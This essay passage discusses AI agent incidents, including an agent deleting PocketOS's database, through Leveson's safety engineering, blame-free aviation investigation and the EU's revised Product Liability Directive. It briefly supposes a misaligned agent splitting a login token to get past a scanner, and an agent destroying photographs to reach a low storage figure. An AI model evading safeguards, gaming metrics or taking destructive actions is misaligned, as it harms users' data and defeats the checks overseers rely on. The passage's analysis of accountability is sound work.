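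Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, separates reliability from safety. By reliability she means that each part does what its designers specified, which differs slightly from the consistency that researchers measure in AI agents. Safety is the absence of accidents, and it is a property of the whole system. One of her examples in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Most likely, the legs produced an expected stray signal when they unfolded, and the software interpreted it as a landing and switched off the engines too early. The legs worked and the software followed its requirements, but the requirements had left out the stray signal.

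The PocketOS deletion fits this description fairly well. The causes included the agent's wrong guess, but also an overly broad access token, a missing confirmation step and backups stored with the data. Someone who asks only whether the agent meant well will miss the last three, which are also worth fixing.

Shah and colleagues cite Leveson when they argue that safety engineering can deal with mistakes. But her distinction also casts some doubt on their view that making AI systems more capable is much of the remedy. If accidents come from how sound parts fit together, improving one part may not prevent them. However, Shah and colleagues don't rely on capability where the stakes are highest, and their separate safety checks and staged deployment fit well with Leveson's approach.

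Her tradition also has a limit. Engineers who expect parts to fail, but not to search for gaps in the safeguards, will underestimate a misaligned agent. A stray signal doesn't cut a login token in half to get past a scanner, but such an agent might. Even if a company wants defences against mistakes in any case, it needs to know something about motive to decide how strong they must be.

### Who answers?

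Aviation safety investigators avoid assigning blame. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation told The Straits Times, in *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, that their purpose is to find out what happened and prevent it from happening again. He thought this approach was particularly relevant to AI. Anthropic has taken a step in that direction by agreeing to let METR investigate its incidents independently, with wide access to its records and staff.

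Politicians also want somebody to be accountable. According to a letter on the website of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic missed an April incident for about three months and began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter said there was no indication that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic has since found an earlier incident, from January. This complaint is about the company's competence, and it would be just as serious if every model involved had been aligned.

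From December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive will give European courts a more direct way to hold companies responsible. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and how its ability to keep learning affects its safety.

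None of this requires anyone to work out what the AI system was trying to do. An agent that destroys a family's photographs because it misread a folder may be as defective as one that destroys them to get a low storage figure. Technical complexity also protects companies less than it used to. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. They can also make presumptions in the claimant's favour when a defect is likely but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

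If a firm builds an agent on another company's model and the model is defective, the victim may be able to claim against both companies. A company can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party contributed to the damage.

But the directive leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes don't count. The office manager's firm therefore gets nothing for its leases, and PocketOS would have got nothing for its database. Both would have to rely on their contracts or other law. The small websites that crashed under an agent's requests would probably have no claim either.

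Under the earlier calculation, a firm prevents a fault if its share of the harm exceeds the cost of prevention. The directive raises that share when people are injured, including bystanders who never bought the product, but does little when businesses are harmed. Companies may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for systems that fail in ways their makers did not expect.

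Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026 and may limit or drop that last defence, so the rules will vary between countries. They will apply only to products that reach the market after that date. The models behind the incidents of 2026 were already in use by then, so people harmed by them will have to rely on older laws.
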